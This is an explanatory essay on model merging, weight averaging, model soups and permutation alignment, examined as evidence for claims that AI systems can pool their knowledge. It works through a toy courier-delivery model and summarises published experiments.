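# Model merging and weight averaging as evidence about whether AI systems can merge their knowledge

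## The claim that AI systems can merge what they know

Model merging means computing the weights of one neural network from the weights of several others, usually by averaging them or by adding up the changes that training made to each. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what a network does. The largest language models have on the order of a trillion of them. Engineers merge models because the average of several versions can be more accurate than any single version, and because a merge can combine skills from separate training runs in one network with very little computation. A related technique lets machines in different places train the same model by repeatedly averaging their copies of it.

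These techniques also come up in the debate about AI risk. People pass on knowledge slowly, by talking, writing and demonstrating. Several writers hold that AI systems avoid this limit because they can directly combine what they have learned. Some of these writers mean copies of a single model, others mean a central AI that absorbs what its specialised copies learned on the job, and a few mean systems that different companies built separately. An experiment that supports one of these claims may be irrelevant to the others.

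### A model with two weights

A toy example helps to show what combining knowledge would involve. Suppose a courier company uses a model to predict how many minutes a delivery will take. The model multiplies the distance in kilometres by one weight, a, and the number of parcels by another, b, then adds the results. The starting weights are arbitrary, say a = 2 and b = 1. For a trip of 3 kilometres with 2 parcels, the model predicts 2 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 8 minutes, but the trip took 20.

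The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the model is. If the company uses the square of the error, the loss on this trip is (8 − 20)² = 144. The gradient gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight alone went up slightly. Here it is −72 for a and −48 for b, so raising either weight slightly would lower the loss. Training takes a small step in that direction. With a step size of 0.01, a becomes 2.72 and b becomes 1.48, which raises the prediction to 11.12 minutes and lowers the loss to about 79. Training then takes another step using the next delivery.

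Language models learn in much the same way, except that they have billions of weights or more in many layers, and a weight in an early layer affects the output only through the layers after it. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, explained in a StarTalk interview transcribed by Singju Post (2026) that it would take more or less forever to adjust one weight at a time and keep each change that improves the answer. A model may have a billion weights, and each needs many changes. Backpropagation, which Hinton helped to establish in the 1980s, uses calculus to work out for all the weights at once which way each should move.

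Suppose the company trains its model on deliveries from the whole country until the weights settle at a = 4 and b = 2. This long first stage on broad data is called pretraining, and it produces the base model. (For a language model, pretraining means predicting the next word across an enormous body of text.) Fine-tuning is further training of the base model on narrower data. The branch in a hilly city trains a copy on local trips, which raises a to 6 and leaves b at 2. Another branch serves apartment blocks without lifts, and its copy ends up with a = 4 and b = 5. Each copy is now a specialist, and what it has learned since the split is its difference from the base model. That difference is +2 on a for the hills and +3 on b for the stairs.

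### Identical copies that average their changes

The idea that digital minds could share knowledge in ways people cannot is older than today's chatbots. In a 2012 paper, Kaj Sotala listed copying and the transfer of skills among the advantages of digital minds. In the third chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom imagined a billion copies of a program that periodically synchronise their databases, so that each copy knows whatever any other learned in the past hour. He added that direct transfer requires a common format for storing knowledge, so not every pair of machine intelligences could do it.

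Sotala and Bostrom wrote about hypothetical minds, whereas Hinton made the claim about networks that already exist. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, the abstract of a 2023 talk at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he explained how their hardware lets them share knowledge. If a computer learns by exploiting the quirks of its own analog circuits, as a brain does, its knowledge is lost when the hardware fails. Another machine can acquire that knowledge only by mimicking the first one's outputs, which Hinton called "a slow and painful process". Digital hardware lets many machines run exactly the same model, so thousands of "identical digital agents" can each train on a different dataset and share what they learn by averaging their weight changes. Hinton gave this as the reason chatbots such as GPT-4 can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

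The same-model claim is that copies of one model can learn separately and then combine what each has learned. Hinton has continued to make this claim. In the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* in June 2025, he described "multiple copies of exactly the same neural network" that average their weights. He explained the process again a year later on Alex Kantrowitz's podcast, in a passage reproduced in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*. Each copy works out how to change its weights to absorb its own data, and then all the copies apply the average of those changes. In another excerpt from the interview, CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI architecture*, he recalled that he had always expected AI to get smarter by working more like the brain, until he realised that this kind of sharing gave digital systems something much better.

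If the two courier branches do as Hinton describes, a rises by 1 and b by 1.5, and both branches end up with a = 5 and b = 3.5. For a 10-kilometre trip with one parcel in the hilly city, the base model predicts 42 minutes, the hill specialist 62, and the averaged model 53.5. The averaged model is better in the hills than the base model but worse than the specialist.

The mathematics is simpler if the copies average after every step instead of once at the end. If L₁ and L₂ are the losses on the two copies' data, the average of the two gradients, ½(∇L₁ + ∇L₂), is exactly the gradient of the average loss, ½(L₁ + L₂), as long as both copies have the same weights when they compute it. Copies that synchronise at every step therefore do what one model would do if it trained on both sets of data together, only faster. Developers train large models across thousands of chips in roughly this way, so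 Hinton's claim, taken as an explanation of why chatbots know so much, describes ordinary practice. It is uncertain how long copies can learn separately before their average stops being useful.

Hinton usually attaches a number to the claim. On the June 2026 podcast he said that copies with a trillion connections exchange about a trillion bits each time they average. In his lectures he compares this with human speech, which he puts at about 100 bits a sentence. The figures vary between talks. In a January 2026 lecture summarised by Stellar Moments, he gave a billion bits, which is ten million times as much as a sentence, and the phrase in the Bristol abstract is "millions of times more efficient". In Queen's University's *Living with Alien Beings* lecture of 29 January 2026, according to the Stellar Moments summary, the advantage was a factor of billions. The same lecture included an analogy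 that is probably clearer than any of the figures, in which a thousand students each take one course, keep sharing weights, and after a few years all know the content of all thousand courses.

The inconsistency matters little, since even the lowest figure is huge. A better reason for caution is that the figure counts numbers sent rather than knowledge gained. The two courier branches exchange two numbers whether their copies learned a great deal or nothing. Researchers can test how much of the exchange training needs by making copies average less often or send less.

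Averaging two unrelated networks does not give a sensible model, as the courier example shows. Suppose a rival company builds a model that matches the hill specialist exactly but stores the parcel weight first, so its list is (2, 6) where the specialist's is (6, 2). Averaging the lists position by position gives (4, 4), which predicts 44 minutes for the trip on which both models predict 62. This does not count against Hinton, who wrote "identical" in 2023 and "exactly the same" in 2025. His claim is about copies with a shared ancestor, which keep each weight in the same position.

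Other objections do address what Hinton said. *인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가* ("Do AI copies really learn and share instantly?"), an opinion piece in the Korean outlet OhmyNews, points out that language models do not learn while they serve users. Developers train them before release, and a chatbot seems to remember a conversation only because the system stores the text and feeds it back in, with the weights unchanged. This seems right about current products, and it is a fair reply to Hinton's looser remark that copies "can share what they know instantly". It does not apply to his 2023 wording, which is about how chatbots acquire their knowledge.

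The same writer's more serious worry is conflict. Training on one server's data may lower a weight that training on another's raises, and the average of the two changes may suit neither set of data. But a single model trained on both sets would also have to compromise, so conflict alone does not show that averaging is worse than training together. That depends on how much more averaging loses. The writer also argues that different chips round their arithmetic differently and so never run truly identical copies. This objection looks weaker, because copies trained on different data already differ by far more than rounding errors.

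### A central model that takes back what its specialists learn

Dwarkesh Patel's *What fully automated firms will look like* (January 2025) makes the more ambitious central-model claim, that one central AI can absorb what its specialised copies learn on the job. Dwarkesh, who hosts an interview podcast on AI and developed the essay with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, imagines a company in which AIs do every job, including management. His example is Google, whose human chief executive, Sundar Pichai, sees filtered reports and dashboards and cannot take in the whole firm. An AI successor, "mega-Sundar", might learn from everything its copies encounter, down to each customer conversation and engineering decision. It would keep sending out specialised copies and reabsorbing what they had learned.

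Dwarkesh describes the essay as casual speculation and says he is "25% sure this roughly describes how firms of AGIs will actually work", where an AGI is an AI that can do basically anything a human can. The 25% covers the whole picture, including firms that replicate themselves and may grow much larger than today's, so it isn't his probability that reabsorption in particular would work. Some of his wording sounds much more confident than 25%, such as "perfect knowledge transfer" and "approximately no miscommunication, ever again".

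Dwarkesh also says explicitly that absorption "doesn't have to be a naive process of gradient updating and averaging". Mega-Sundar could instead use written summaries, shared latent representations (the internal numbers that a network computes while it processes an input), or "surgical modification of the weights" to insert a specific insight. This makes the claim hard to test with merging experiments, because absorption could still work by one of these other routes even if averaging fails. Successful averaging would only partly support the claim, because the copies that Dwarkesh describes are "distilled". A distilled model is usually smaller than the model it came from, and there is no straightforward way to average two networks with different numbers of weights.

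Surgery on the weights seems the most speculative of the routes he lists, though there is now a little evidence for it. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* reports work by Rikiya Takehi, a doctoral student at MIT, and his collaborators on GPT-6 Astra, a large language model from OpenAI. According to their blog post, Astra identified from the weights alone that another model had learned to play the video game Pong. It also repaired a known bug in a small language model by changing its weights, which raised that model's score on a popular maths test sixfold. The models Astra edited were thousands of times smaller than Astra. Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher who took no part in the work, thinks the ability probably emerged only because Astra's training had included earlier human-led experiments of the same kind. Mega-Sundar would have to edit a network of its own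 size and insert what a specialist had spent months learning, which is much harder than fixing a known bug.

The different-origins claim is that AI systems built by different developers from different starting points can merge into one system. It comes up mostly in discussions of cooperation. For example, Wei Dai, who writes about decision theory and AI risk, suggests that AIs might merge to cooperate.

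### Copying, merging, distilling and messaging

Part of the appeal of these claims comes from running together four things that one can do with models.

Copying duplicates the weights. If the courier company types 6 and 2 into a second machine, that machine predicts exactly as well as the first, but the two together contain no knowledge that the first lacked. Hinton pointed out on StarTalk that copying also makes a model immortal in a sense, because one can save the weights, destroy all the hardware, and bring the model back later on new machines. Much of the essay on automated firms depends only on copying. A million AI engineers as skilled as the best human ones, or copies of AI Sundar in place of Google's 30,000 middle managers, would not require any copy to learn from another.

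Merging computes a new set of weights from several sets that already differ, as in the average (5, 3.5) above. It is attractive because it needs little or no further training. But it combines weights position by position, so it depends on each position playing the same role in every model.

Distilling trains one model to imitate the outputs of another. The hill specialist predicts times for several thousand made-up trips, and a new model is trained to minimize the squared difference between its predictions and the specialist's. The new model can have any size and internal arrangement, since the training doesn't use the specialist's weights. Distilling does require another round of training, and the new model learns only what the chosen examples bring out. If every made-up trip has exactly one parcel, the new model can't learn how much of the time is due to the parcel and how much is a fixed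 time for setting out. According to TeamDay's *Geoffrey Hinton*, a summary of one of his talks, Hinton regards human teaching as an inefficient form of distillation.

*A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) uses "distillation" more broadly, for any process that lastingly builds a teacher's knowledge into a student's components, in whatever form. The teacher may even be the same agent drawing on its own past experience. Under that definition, a note that an agent saves and reloads for later tasks would probably count, though no weight has changed. The narrower sense, training on outputs, is the useful one for questions about merging. The survey also requires the student to still have the knowledge in later tasks, which rules out knowledge received for only one interaction. This requirement applies in either sense.

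Messaging falls on the other side of that line. One model sends another some text or latent representations, and the receiver uses them without changing its weights. Mega-Sundar's "explicit summaries" are messages unless someone trains mega-Sundar on them. Dwarkesh suggests in a footnote that AIs may prefer to communicate in discrete tokens (the word-like units that language models read and write), because a narrow channel forces the sender to compress information into something useful. This is in tension with his picture of minds that share everything in full fidelity.

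AI systems can achieve a lot by exchanging messages, without any merging. On StarTalk, Hinton described a Microsoft system for medical diagnosis in which several copies of one AI take on different roles and talk to each other, and said it does better than most doctors. In his account, the copies gained from one another only by talking, as human doctors do.

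## Averaging models that share an ancestor

In the courier model, averaging the weights gives the same result as averaging the predictions. For the 10-kilometre trip, the hill specialist predicts 62 minutes, the stairs specialist predicts 45, and the averaged model predicts 53.5, which is halfway between them. This happens in any model that only multiplies each input by one weight and adds up the results.

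Averaging models' predictions is often useful because their errors partly cancel. If one model predicts that a trip will take 18 minutes, another predicts 23 and the trip takes 20, the average of 20.5 is closer than either prediction. An ensemble is a group of models whose outputs are averaged. Running an ensemble of ten models takes ten times as much computation as running one, while a single model with averaged weights takes no more than any of the ten.

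Averaging can fail in neural networks because they have several layers, and the weights in one layer multiply the results of the layer before. Suppose the courier company predicts the time from the distance alone, but multiplies the distance by two weights, u and v, so that the prediction for one kilometre is u × v. The correct answer is 6 minutes. A model with u = 2 and v = 3 is perfect, and so is a model with u = −2 and v = −3, but their average has u = 0 and v = 0 and predicts zero minutes for every trip. If the second model instead has u = 3 and v = 2, the average has u = 2.5 and v = 2.5 and predicts 6.25 minutes, which is nearly right. The two parents make identical predictions in both cases, but they have similar weights only in the case where averaging works.

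### The loss barrier

Researchers test whether two networks can be averaged by moving along the straight line between them and measuring the loss on the way. Write θ₁ and θ₂ for the complete lists of weights. For a fraction t between 0 and 1, the mixture (1 − t)θ₁ + tθ₂ is a network somewhere on the line, and t = ½ gives the plain average. The loss barrier is the highest loss on the line, minus the mean loss of the two networks at its ends:

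barrier = max over t of loss((1 − t)θ₁ + tθ₂) − ½ [loss(θ₁) + loss(θ₂)]

With squared error on the one-kilometre trip, the barrier is 36 between (2, 3) and (−2, −3), and 0.0625 between (2, 3) and (3, 2). Two networks have linear mode connectivity when the barrier between them is close to zero (a "mode" is a trained network with low loss). *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) measured the barrier using the share of images a network gets wrong instead of the loss, and counted any barrier below 2 percentage points as zero.

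There is also a mathematical limit on how bad the average can be. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, give it in this form:

loss(½(θ₁ + θ₂)) − ½ [loss(θ₁) + loss(θ₂)] ≤ (L/8) × ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

Here ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ is the straight-line distance between the two lists of weights, and L measures the smoothness of the loss. Moving the weights by a distance s changes the gradient by at most L × s, so a smaller L means a smoother loss.

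In the proof, d is the distance between θ₁ and θ₂, and t is the fraction of the way along the line from θ₁ to θ₂. The loss may curve downwards along this line, but L limits how sharply, so adding ½Ld²t² to the loss makes the sum convex. The value of a convex function at the midpoint is at most the mean of its values at the two ends. The added term is Ld²/8 at the midpoint, and its mean over the two ends is Ld²/4. The loss at the midpoint therefore exceeds the mean loss at the ends by at most Ld²/8, which is the bound.

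For the two-weight courier model, L is 26 on both lines. The squared distance is 2 for the close pair and 52 for the distant pair, so the bound on how much worse the averages can be is 6.5 for the close pair and 169 for the distant pair. The averages are actually worse by 0.0625 and 36, so the bound can be very loose.

Starting from the same base model helps because two copies trained briefly usually stay close to it, and therefore to each other. The bound depends on the square of the distance between them, so halving that distance divides the bound by four.

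Song and Zheng also assume that both models have roughly finished training, so that their gradients are near zero. The proof above doesn't need this assumption, but it does need the slope to change gradually along the whole line. Nobody has a precise value of L for a large language model, and if L is huge, the bound guarantees nothing even when the models are close together. So the bound makes it plausible that a shared start matters, but only experiments can show how much the models have to share.

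### How much training the models must share

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, ran an early test with two small networks that read handwritten digits. They trained each network on a separate set of 600 examples until it was starting to memorise them. The average of the two networks was bad when they had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same random weights, it had a much lower loss on the full training set than either parent.

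The average did better than both networks, each of which had seen examples that the other had not. This seems to strongly support the same-model claim, but both networks were learning the same thing, since each set of 600 examples was a random sample from one collection of digits. The experiment was the starting point for federated averaging, in which copies of a model repeatedly train, average their weights and restart from the average.

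A shared random start is not enough for larger networks. Frankle and colleagues trained an image classifier for some number of steps, made two copies, and trained both to the end on the same images, varying only the order of the images and the small random alterations applied to them during training. They measured the barrier between the finished copies and repeated the procedure for many splitting points.

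When the copies split at the start of training, only the smallest network, a digit reader with 266,000 weights, passed the test. For all the others, the error on the line between the copies rose to the level of random guessing. McMahan and colleagues' success with a shared random start therefore probably depended on a small network and an easy task.

Averaging worked when the copies split later in training. For two networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes, the copies needed to share only the first 3% and 1.5% of training. For two larger networks trained on ImageNet, a much bigger photo collection with a thousand classes, they needed to share the first 20% and 16%. Having less time to drift apart after a later split doesn't seem to explain this. When Frankle and colleagues gave copies of the two CIFAR-10 networks a full-length training run after the split,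 the barriers were indistinguishable from before. Something early in training seems to determine which region the network ends up in.

One would expect fine-tuned versions of the same pretrained model to be easy to average, since that model has already been through far more than the first 20% of a training run. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) tested image networks by fine-tuning two copies of a network pretrained on ImageNet on each of several collections, including photos, quick doodles and chest X-rays. There was generally no barrier between the two fine-tuned versions, and some points on the line between them performed slightly better than either version. Networks trained on the same collections from random weights had clear barriers between them, and these were only slightly smaller when both networks started from the same random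 weights.

Neyshabur and colleagues also measured distances, so their experiment can be compared with the bound. On clip art, two fine-tuned versions were 178 apart and two networks trained from scratch were 822 apart. The squared distances differ by a factor of about 21, which fits the explanation well. On chest X-rays, the distances were 200 and 255, so the squared distances differ by a factor of only 1.6. The networks trained from scratch still had a barrier between them, so distance can't be the whole explanation. The loss presumably also curves more sharply between networks that never shared any training.

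Sharing a pretrained model does not guarantee that averaging will work either. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) repeated this kind of test on language tasks, such as judging whether two sentences are paraphrases. Fine-tuned versions of one pretrained model sometimes fell into a few groups with barriers between them. Models that were linearly connected tended to handle unfamiliar kinds of text similarly. So two copies of a language model could learn the same task from the same data but settle on different rules of thumb, and their average may then be worse than either. This seems like a more serious problem for the same-model claim than anything in the image experiments, because the claim is mostly about language models.

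More recent work on language models confirms that separately pretrained networks do not average well. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that averages of such models scored close to random on standard tests, and that most successes with averaging come from fine-tuning. In a similar experiment with GPT-2, an older and smaller language model, *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a substantial barrier on the straight line between separately trained networks, but also a curved path that avoided it. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (Yao, Zhang and Tian, 2026) reports that researchers commonly see linear mode connectivity when the networks share an early part of their training, or when someone has rearranged the units of one network to match the other, which is a separate technique.

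### Model soups

The simplest way to ensure that models share an ancestor is to take them all from one training run. Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018) did this in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*, using a method they called stochastic weight averaging. Developers normally shrink the training steps towards the end of a run so that the weights settle. Izmailov and colleagues instead kept the step size constant, or raised and lowered it in cycles, so that the weights kept moving around a region of low loss. They then averaged the weights from several points in the run. The averaged network did better on test images than conventionally trained networks, with almost no extra computation. It also lay in a flatter region, where small changes to the weights do little harm. One can picture the run circling the edge of a basin, with the average nearer the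 middle.

Model soups apply the same idea to several runs. Developers often fine-tune a base model dozens of times with different settings, such as the step size, the number of passes over the data and the random alterations to the images. They keep the version that does best on held-out data (examples not used in training) and discard the rest. *Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) proposed averaging the versions instead and compared two main recipes.

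The uniform soup is the average of every version. The greedy soup is more selective. It works as follows:

1. Rank the versions by their accuracy on the held-out data, and put the best one in the soup.
2. Take the next version, average it with those already in the soup, and test the result on the held-out data.
3. Keep the new version if accuracy has not fallen, and otherwise leave it out.
4. Repeat until every version has had its turn.

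The greedy soup can't do worse than the best single version on the held-out data, because it starts from that version and adds another only if accuracy on that data doesn't drop. This guarantee doesn't extend to new data, so Wortsman and colleagues measured the results on separate test images.

"Model soups" reports fine-tuning CLIP, a model pretrained on images paired with text, 72 times on ImageNet. The fine-tuned versions were also tested on five other image collections that differ from ImageNet, for instance by using sketches in place of photos. The greedy recipe kept 5 of the 72 versions.

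| Fine-tuned CLIP models | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Average on five shifted collections (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best single version on ImageNet | 80.38 | 47.83 |
| Uniform soup of all 72 | 79.97 | 51.45 |
| Greedy soup of 5 | 81.03 | 50.75 |
| Ensemble of all 72 (72 times the running cost) | 81.19 | 50.77 |

The uniform soup was slightly worse than the best single version on ImageNet. Some of the 72 runs had used large step sizes, which took them far from the base model and put barriers between them and the rest. The greedy recipe leaves these versions out because they are also less accurate. On the shifted collections, both soups beat the best single version by about three points, several times the greedy soup's gain on ImageNet. The greedy soup also came close to the ensemble, as one would expect if averaging weights is roughly the same as averaging predictions.

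Their most prominent result came from a much larger image model, ViT-G, which they fine-tuned 58 times. The greedy soup combined 14 of these versions and scored 90.94% on ImageNet, against 90.72% for the single version that had done best on the held-out data. Even the single version with the highest test score reached only 90.78%. The soup's score was a record at the time, just above the previous 90.88%.

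The gain of 0.22 points is about 110 of the 50,000 test images. It is small partly because the single versions were already very good, and each included a running average of weights from its own training run. On the shifted collections, the soup scored 85.02%, compared with 84.38% for the version chosen on held-out data.

Soups work best when the versions differ, but not by too much. Wortsman and colleagues measured the angle between the directions in which two fine-tuned versions had moved from the base model. If both versions have moved in nearly the same direction, their average differs little from either. The gain from averaging tended to grow as the angle approached 90 degrees, and varying the training settings produced wider angles than varying only the random order of the data. But at very large step sizes, barriers appeared.

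A soup also lacks some benefits of an ensemble. Ensembles are better calibrated than single models, meaning that their confidence more closely matches how often they are right. Soups of CLIP models were more accurate than single models but no better calibrated. In Wortsman and colleagues' approximation of the gap between the two methods, a loss that curves upwards between the models favours the soup, while large disagreements between the models on inputs where the soup is unsure favour the ensemble.

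The gains were smaller on text. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, 32 times on each of four classification tasks. The greedy soup made no difference on two tasks and added 0.7 and 0.5 points on the others.

Developers use soups for current language models. *Limite 1B* (2026), the technical report on a small language model, describes three training runs from one base checkpoint, on about 6 billion tokens of high-quality text. The runs differed in step size and data order. A uniform average of the three scored higher than each of them and the base checkpoint on a set of 500 maths problems, and the developers released the averaged model. Each percentage point on that set is only five answers, so a small improvement would be hard to tell from luck.

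Other recent results suggest that the gain depends on how much the runs differ. In *POINTS-Long* (2026), averaging two versions of a model for images and text that had trained with different step sizes raised scores by 0.3 to 0.7 points. In *Project Greenhouse* (2026), which concerns search engines, averaging the weights of four runs of the same recipe produced a model that beat the runs' mean score by 0.001 and 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, close to the random variation between runs.

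*Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) found no measurable gain from averaging runs that differed only in their random seed. Two of the original models disagreed on 9.5% of test decisions, but a model made by averaging two of them disagreed with each of its parents on only 5.2%. The averaged model was a compromise between its parents and about as accurate as each of them.

### When the models have learned different things

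All the versions in an ordinary soup learned the same task from the same data, so none of them learned a class of images that the others never saw. They differ mostly in their mistakes, and averaging cancels some of those. This explains why the gains are larger on unfamiliar images, where a single version's quirks cause more errors. Soups are therefore good evidence that averaging can make a model more robust, but weak evidence that it can pool knowledge.

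A low barrier also doesn't show that averaging has combined the parents' knowledge, because the definition compares the loss along the line with the mean loss of the two parents, and each parent may do poorly on the other's task. If the 10-kilometre trip in the courier example actually takes 62 minutes in the hills and 45 in the apartment blocks, each specialist has a squared error of 0 on its own trip and 289 on the other's, for a mean loss of 144.5. The averaged model is off by 8.5 minutes on both trips, for a squared error of about 72. The barrier is zero because no point on the line has a higher loss than the two ends, but the averaged model gets neither trip right, while each specialist gets one exactly right.

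Jin, Ren and colleagues (2022) note in *Dataless Knowledge Fusion by Merging Weights of Language Models* that model soups improve one model by averaging versions fine-tuned on the same dataset. They expect simple averaging to do worse when the models learned from different data.

This expectation is reasonable, but some results go against it. Neyshabur and colleagues also averaged models fine-tuned on different kinds of pictures, such as doodles and photos. The kinds shared 345 categories of object, so a model trained on one could be tested on another. Accuracy rose in the middle of the line between two models, where one might have expected a barrier.

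Wortsman and colleagues also fine-tuned six copies of CLIP on six different datasets, including food, cars and textures. They averaged the copies with the original model and tested the soup on CIFAR-100, which none of the copies had trained on. It scored 6.4 points higher than the original CLIP, though the gain depended heavily on which copies were included. That is a much larger improvement than any of the soups above achieved on ImageNet, and it came from models that had learned different things. But the test was on a seventh task, so it doesn't show whether the soup could still tell cars apart as well as the copy that had trained on cars.

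## Merging models trained from different starting points

Networks that start from different random weights average badly largely because a neural network can store one function in an enormous number of ways.

### The same function in a different order

Consider a network with one input, x, and two hidden units, which sit between the input and the output. Each unit multiplies x by an input weight and applies ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative numbers into zero. The network then multiplies each unit's result by an output weight and adds the two together. Network A computes

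A(x) = ReLU(x) + 3 ReLU(−x)

Network B has the same two units in the opposite order. It computes the same function, because adding two numbers in either order gives the same sum.

| Network | Input weights | Output weights | Output at x = 2 | Output at x = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −1 | 1, 3 | 2 | 6 |
| B | −1, 1 | 3, 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Average of A and B | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 0 | 0 |

The averaged network has input weights of zero, so it outputs 0 for every x. If A's outputs are the correct answers, both parents have zero loss, while the average has a squared error of 4 at one point and 36 at the other. The barrier is the mean of these errors, 20, even though A and B compute the same function. Swapping B's units makes its weights identical to A's and removes the barrier.

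The rival courier company, which stored the parcel weight first, had the same problem, but there it was easy to tell which model weight went with which input because the inputs have names. Hidden units have no names, and the random starting weights largely determine which unit ends up doing which job.

A layer of n units has n! possible orders (n × (n − 1) × … × 1). Each of L hidden layers can have its own order, as long as the next layer's weights are reordered to match, so (n!)^L arrangements of the weights compute the same function. The network above has 2 such arrangements, and a network with three hidden layers of 512 units has about 10^3500. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, count 10^55,109 for ResNet-50, a standard image network. Two separate training runs of networks this large have essentially no chance of arriving at the same order by luck.

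### Lining up the units

Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that there would be no barrier between most networks produced by ordinary gradient descent if their units were first put in the right order. Verma and Elbayad report in *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations* (2024) that Entezari and colleagues found suitable orders for wide networks that read handwritten digits, and that the barrier fell to nearly zero.

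Nobody can try 10^3500 orders, so Ainsworth and colleagues proposed three shortcuts. One of these, activation matching, runs both networks on the same data, records how strongly each hidden unit responds to each example, and pairs the units that respond most alike. Finding the best pairing within a layer is the same problem as assigning workers to jobs, which computers solve quickly.

Weight matching pairs units that have similar weights, and it needs no data. Because a unit's weights connect it to the layers before and after, the best order for one layer depends on the orders of its neighbours. Finding the best solution for the whole network is NP-hard, meaning no known method does it quickly in every case. Ainsworth and colleagues instead reorder one layer at a time while holding the others fixed, and repeat until nothing improves, which takes between a few seconds and a few minutes. Their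 third method searches directly for the order that gives the averaged network the lowest loss. It worked best but needed far more computation.

All three methods greatly reduced the barriers between separately trained networks. For two ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, the barrier disappeared, which nobody had achieved before, but a barrier remained on ImageNet. Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) point out in *BUMP* that Ainsworth and colleagues' method worked only for networks that had a particular kind of normalisation and were 16 to 32 times wider than usual. In Kiss and colleagues' own experiments, aligned networks of standard and double width still had large barriers. Wider layers probably help because each unit has more candidates for a close match.

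Later in 2022, Keller Jordan and colleagues extended the result to other kinds of network with a method called REPAIR, which corrects a loss of variance caused by averaging. Suppose a unit in A and its partner in B each have a variance of 1 across many inputs, and their responses have a correlation of ρ. Their average has a variance of (1 + ρ)/2. If the correlation is 1, the variance stays at 1, but if it is 0.3, the variance falls to 0.65, and the signal gets weaker from layer to layer. REPAIR rescales the units of the averaged network to restore the lost variance.

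In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth and colleagues constructed low-loss networks that no reordering of units can connect without a barrier, so the success of alignment depends on the kind of solution that gradient descent tends to find. Even with reordering, there was a barrier at the start of training, and it shrank gradually as the two networks learned. Units in one network seem to have counterparts in the other only once both networks have learned similar things, which is a reason to doubt that alignment would help two networks that have learned different things.

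Ainsworth and colleagues merged two image networks that had trained on separate datasets. The merged network had a lower loss on test images than either parent, but not a higher accuracy. The loss penalises confident mistakes heavily, so a merged network that made as many mistakes but with less confidence would produce this pattern. Merging may have made the network's confidence match its accuracy better without helping it recognise more images than the better parent.

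The gains in accuracy are tiny even when both networks learn from the same data. Kiss and colleagues trained 100 ResNets on CIFAR-10 at each of several widths and aligned them in pairs. Accuracy rose slightly near the two ends of the line between them, for mixtures of about 90% of one network and 10% of the other, and then dropped towards the midpoint. The average gain at the ends was 0.18 percentage points for networks 16 times the usual width, and less for narrower ones. The gain vanished when they moved the weights by the same amount in a random direction, so the second network does contribute something. Soups of fine-tuned models, by contrast, improved with equal shares.

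Two networks can also be connected by a path that isn't straight. Yao and colleagues joined separately trained image generators, and separately trained models that match images with text, through chains of networks that all have a low loss. At each step, their method moves some of the layers towards the other network, rescales them to restore the variation that averaging removes, and retrains the result on the original data until the loss is low again. Moving all the layers at once failed. The networks in the middle of the chain have a low loss because of this retraining, so the result is evidence about the shape of the loss but doesn't provide a way to merge models with little computation.

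### More than two networks

A population of AI systems that pooled their knowledge would need to align many models at once. If networks B and C are each reordered to match A, they may still not match each other. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) distinguishes a weak claim, that some order connects each pair of networks, from a strong one, that a single order connects each network to all the others at once. Earlier experiments supported only the weak claim. The paper adds some early evidence for the strong one, since the barriers among three networks fell as the networks became wider.

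Git Re-Basin includes a procedure for merging several models, which repeatedly reorders each model's neurons to match the average of the other models. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) points out that the other models are not yet aligned with one another at the start, so their average is a bad network and a poor target. It proposes merging the models in pairs instead, so that eight models become four, then two, then one. This takes more computation, and the errors of each round presumably carry over into the next.

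### The extra freedom of transformers

Current language models are transformers, which have even more ways to store the same function. For each word of a text, a transformer keeps a list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. In each layer, several attention heads move information between words, and then a block of hidden units processes each word separately. The order of the hidden units is arbitrary, as in the small network above, and so is the order of the heads, because the layer adds up their results.

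The shared list allows a different kind of change. Suppose it has only two numbers, (3, 4), and a layer reads it with the weights (1, 2), which gives 1 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 11. Rotating the list by 90 degrees turns it into (−4, 3), and rotating the weights in the same way turns them into (−2, 1). The layer now computes (−2) × (−4) + 1 × 3, which is again 11. If every layer reads and writes in the rotated form, the transformer's output stays the same. The network also normalises the list between layers by scaling it to a standard length, but a rotation doesn't change the length, so this step doesn't interfere. (Some transformers use a slightly different normalisation, which one has to rewrite first.)

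The weights inside each head can also change in some ways without affecting its output. A head computes a query from one word and a key from another, then multiplies them to set how strongly the first word draws on the second. If the query is 6 and the key is 4, the product is 24. Doubling the weights that produce the query and halving those that produce the key gives 12 × 2, which is also 24. With longer queries and keys, any invertible matrix can replace the factor of two, as long as its inverse cancels it on the other side.

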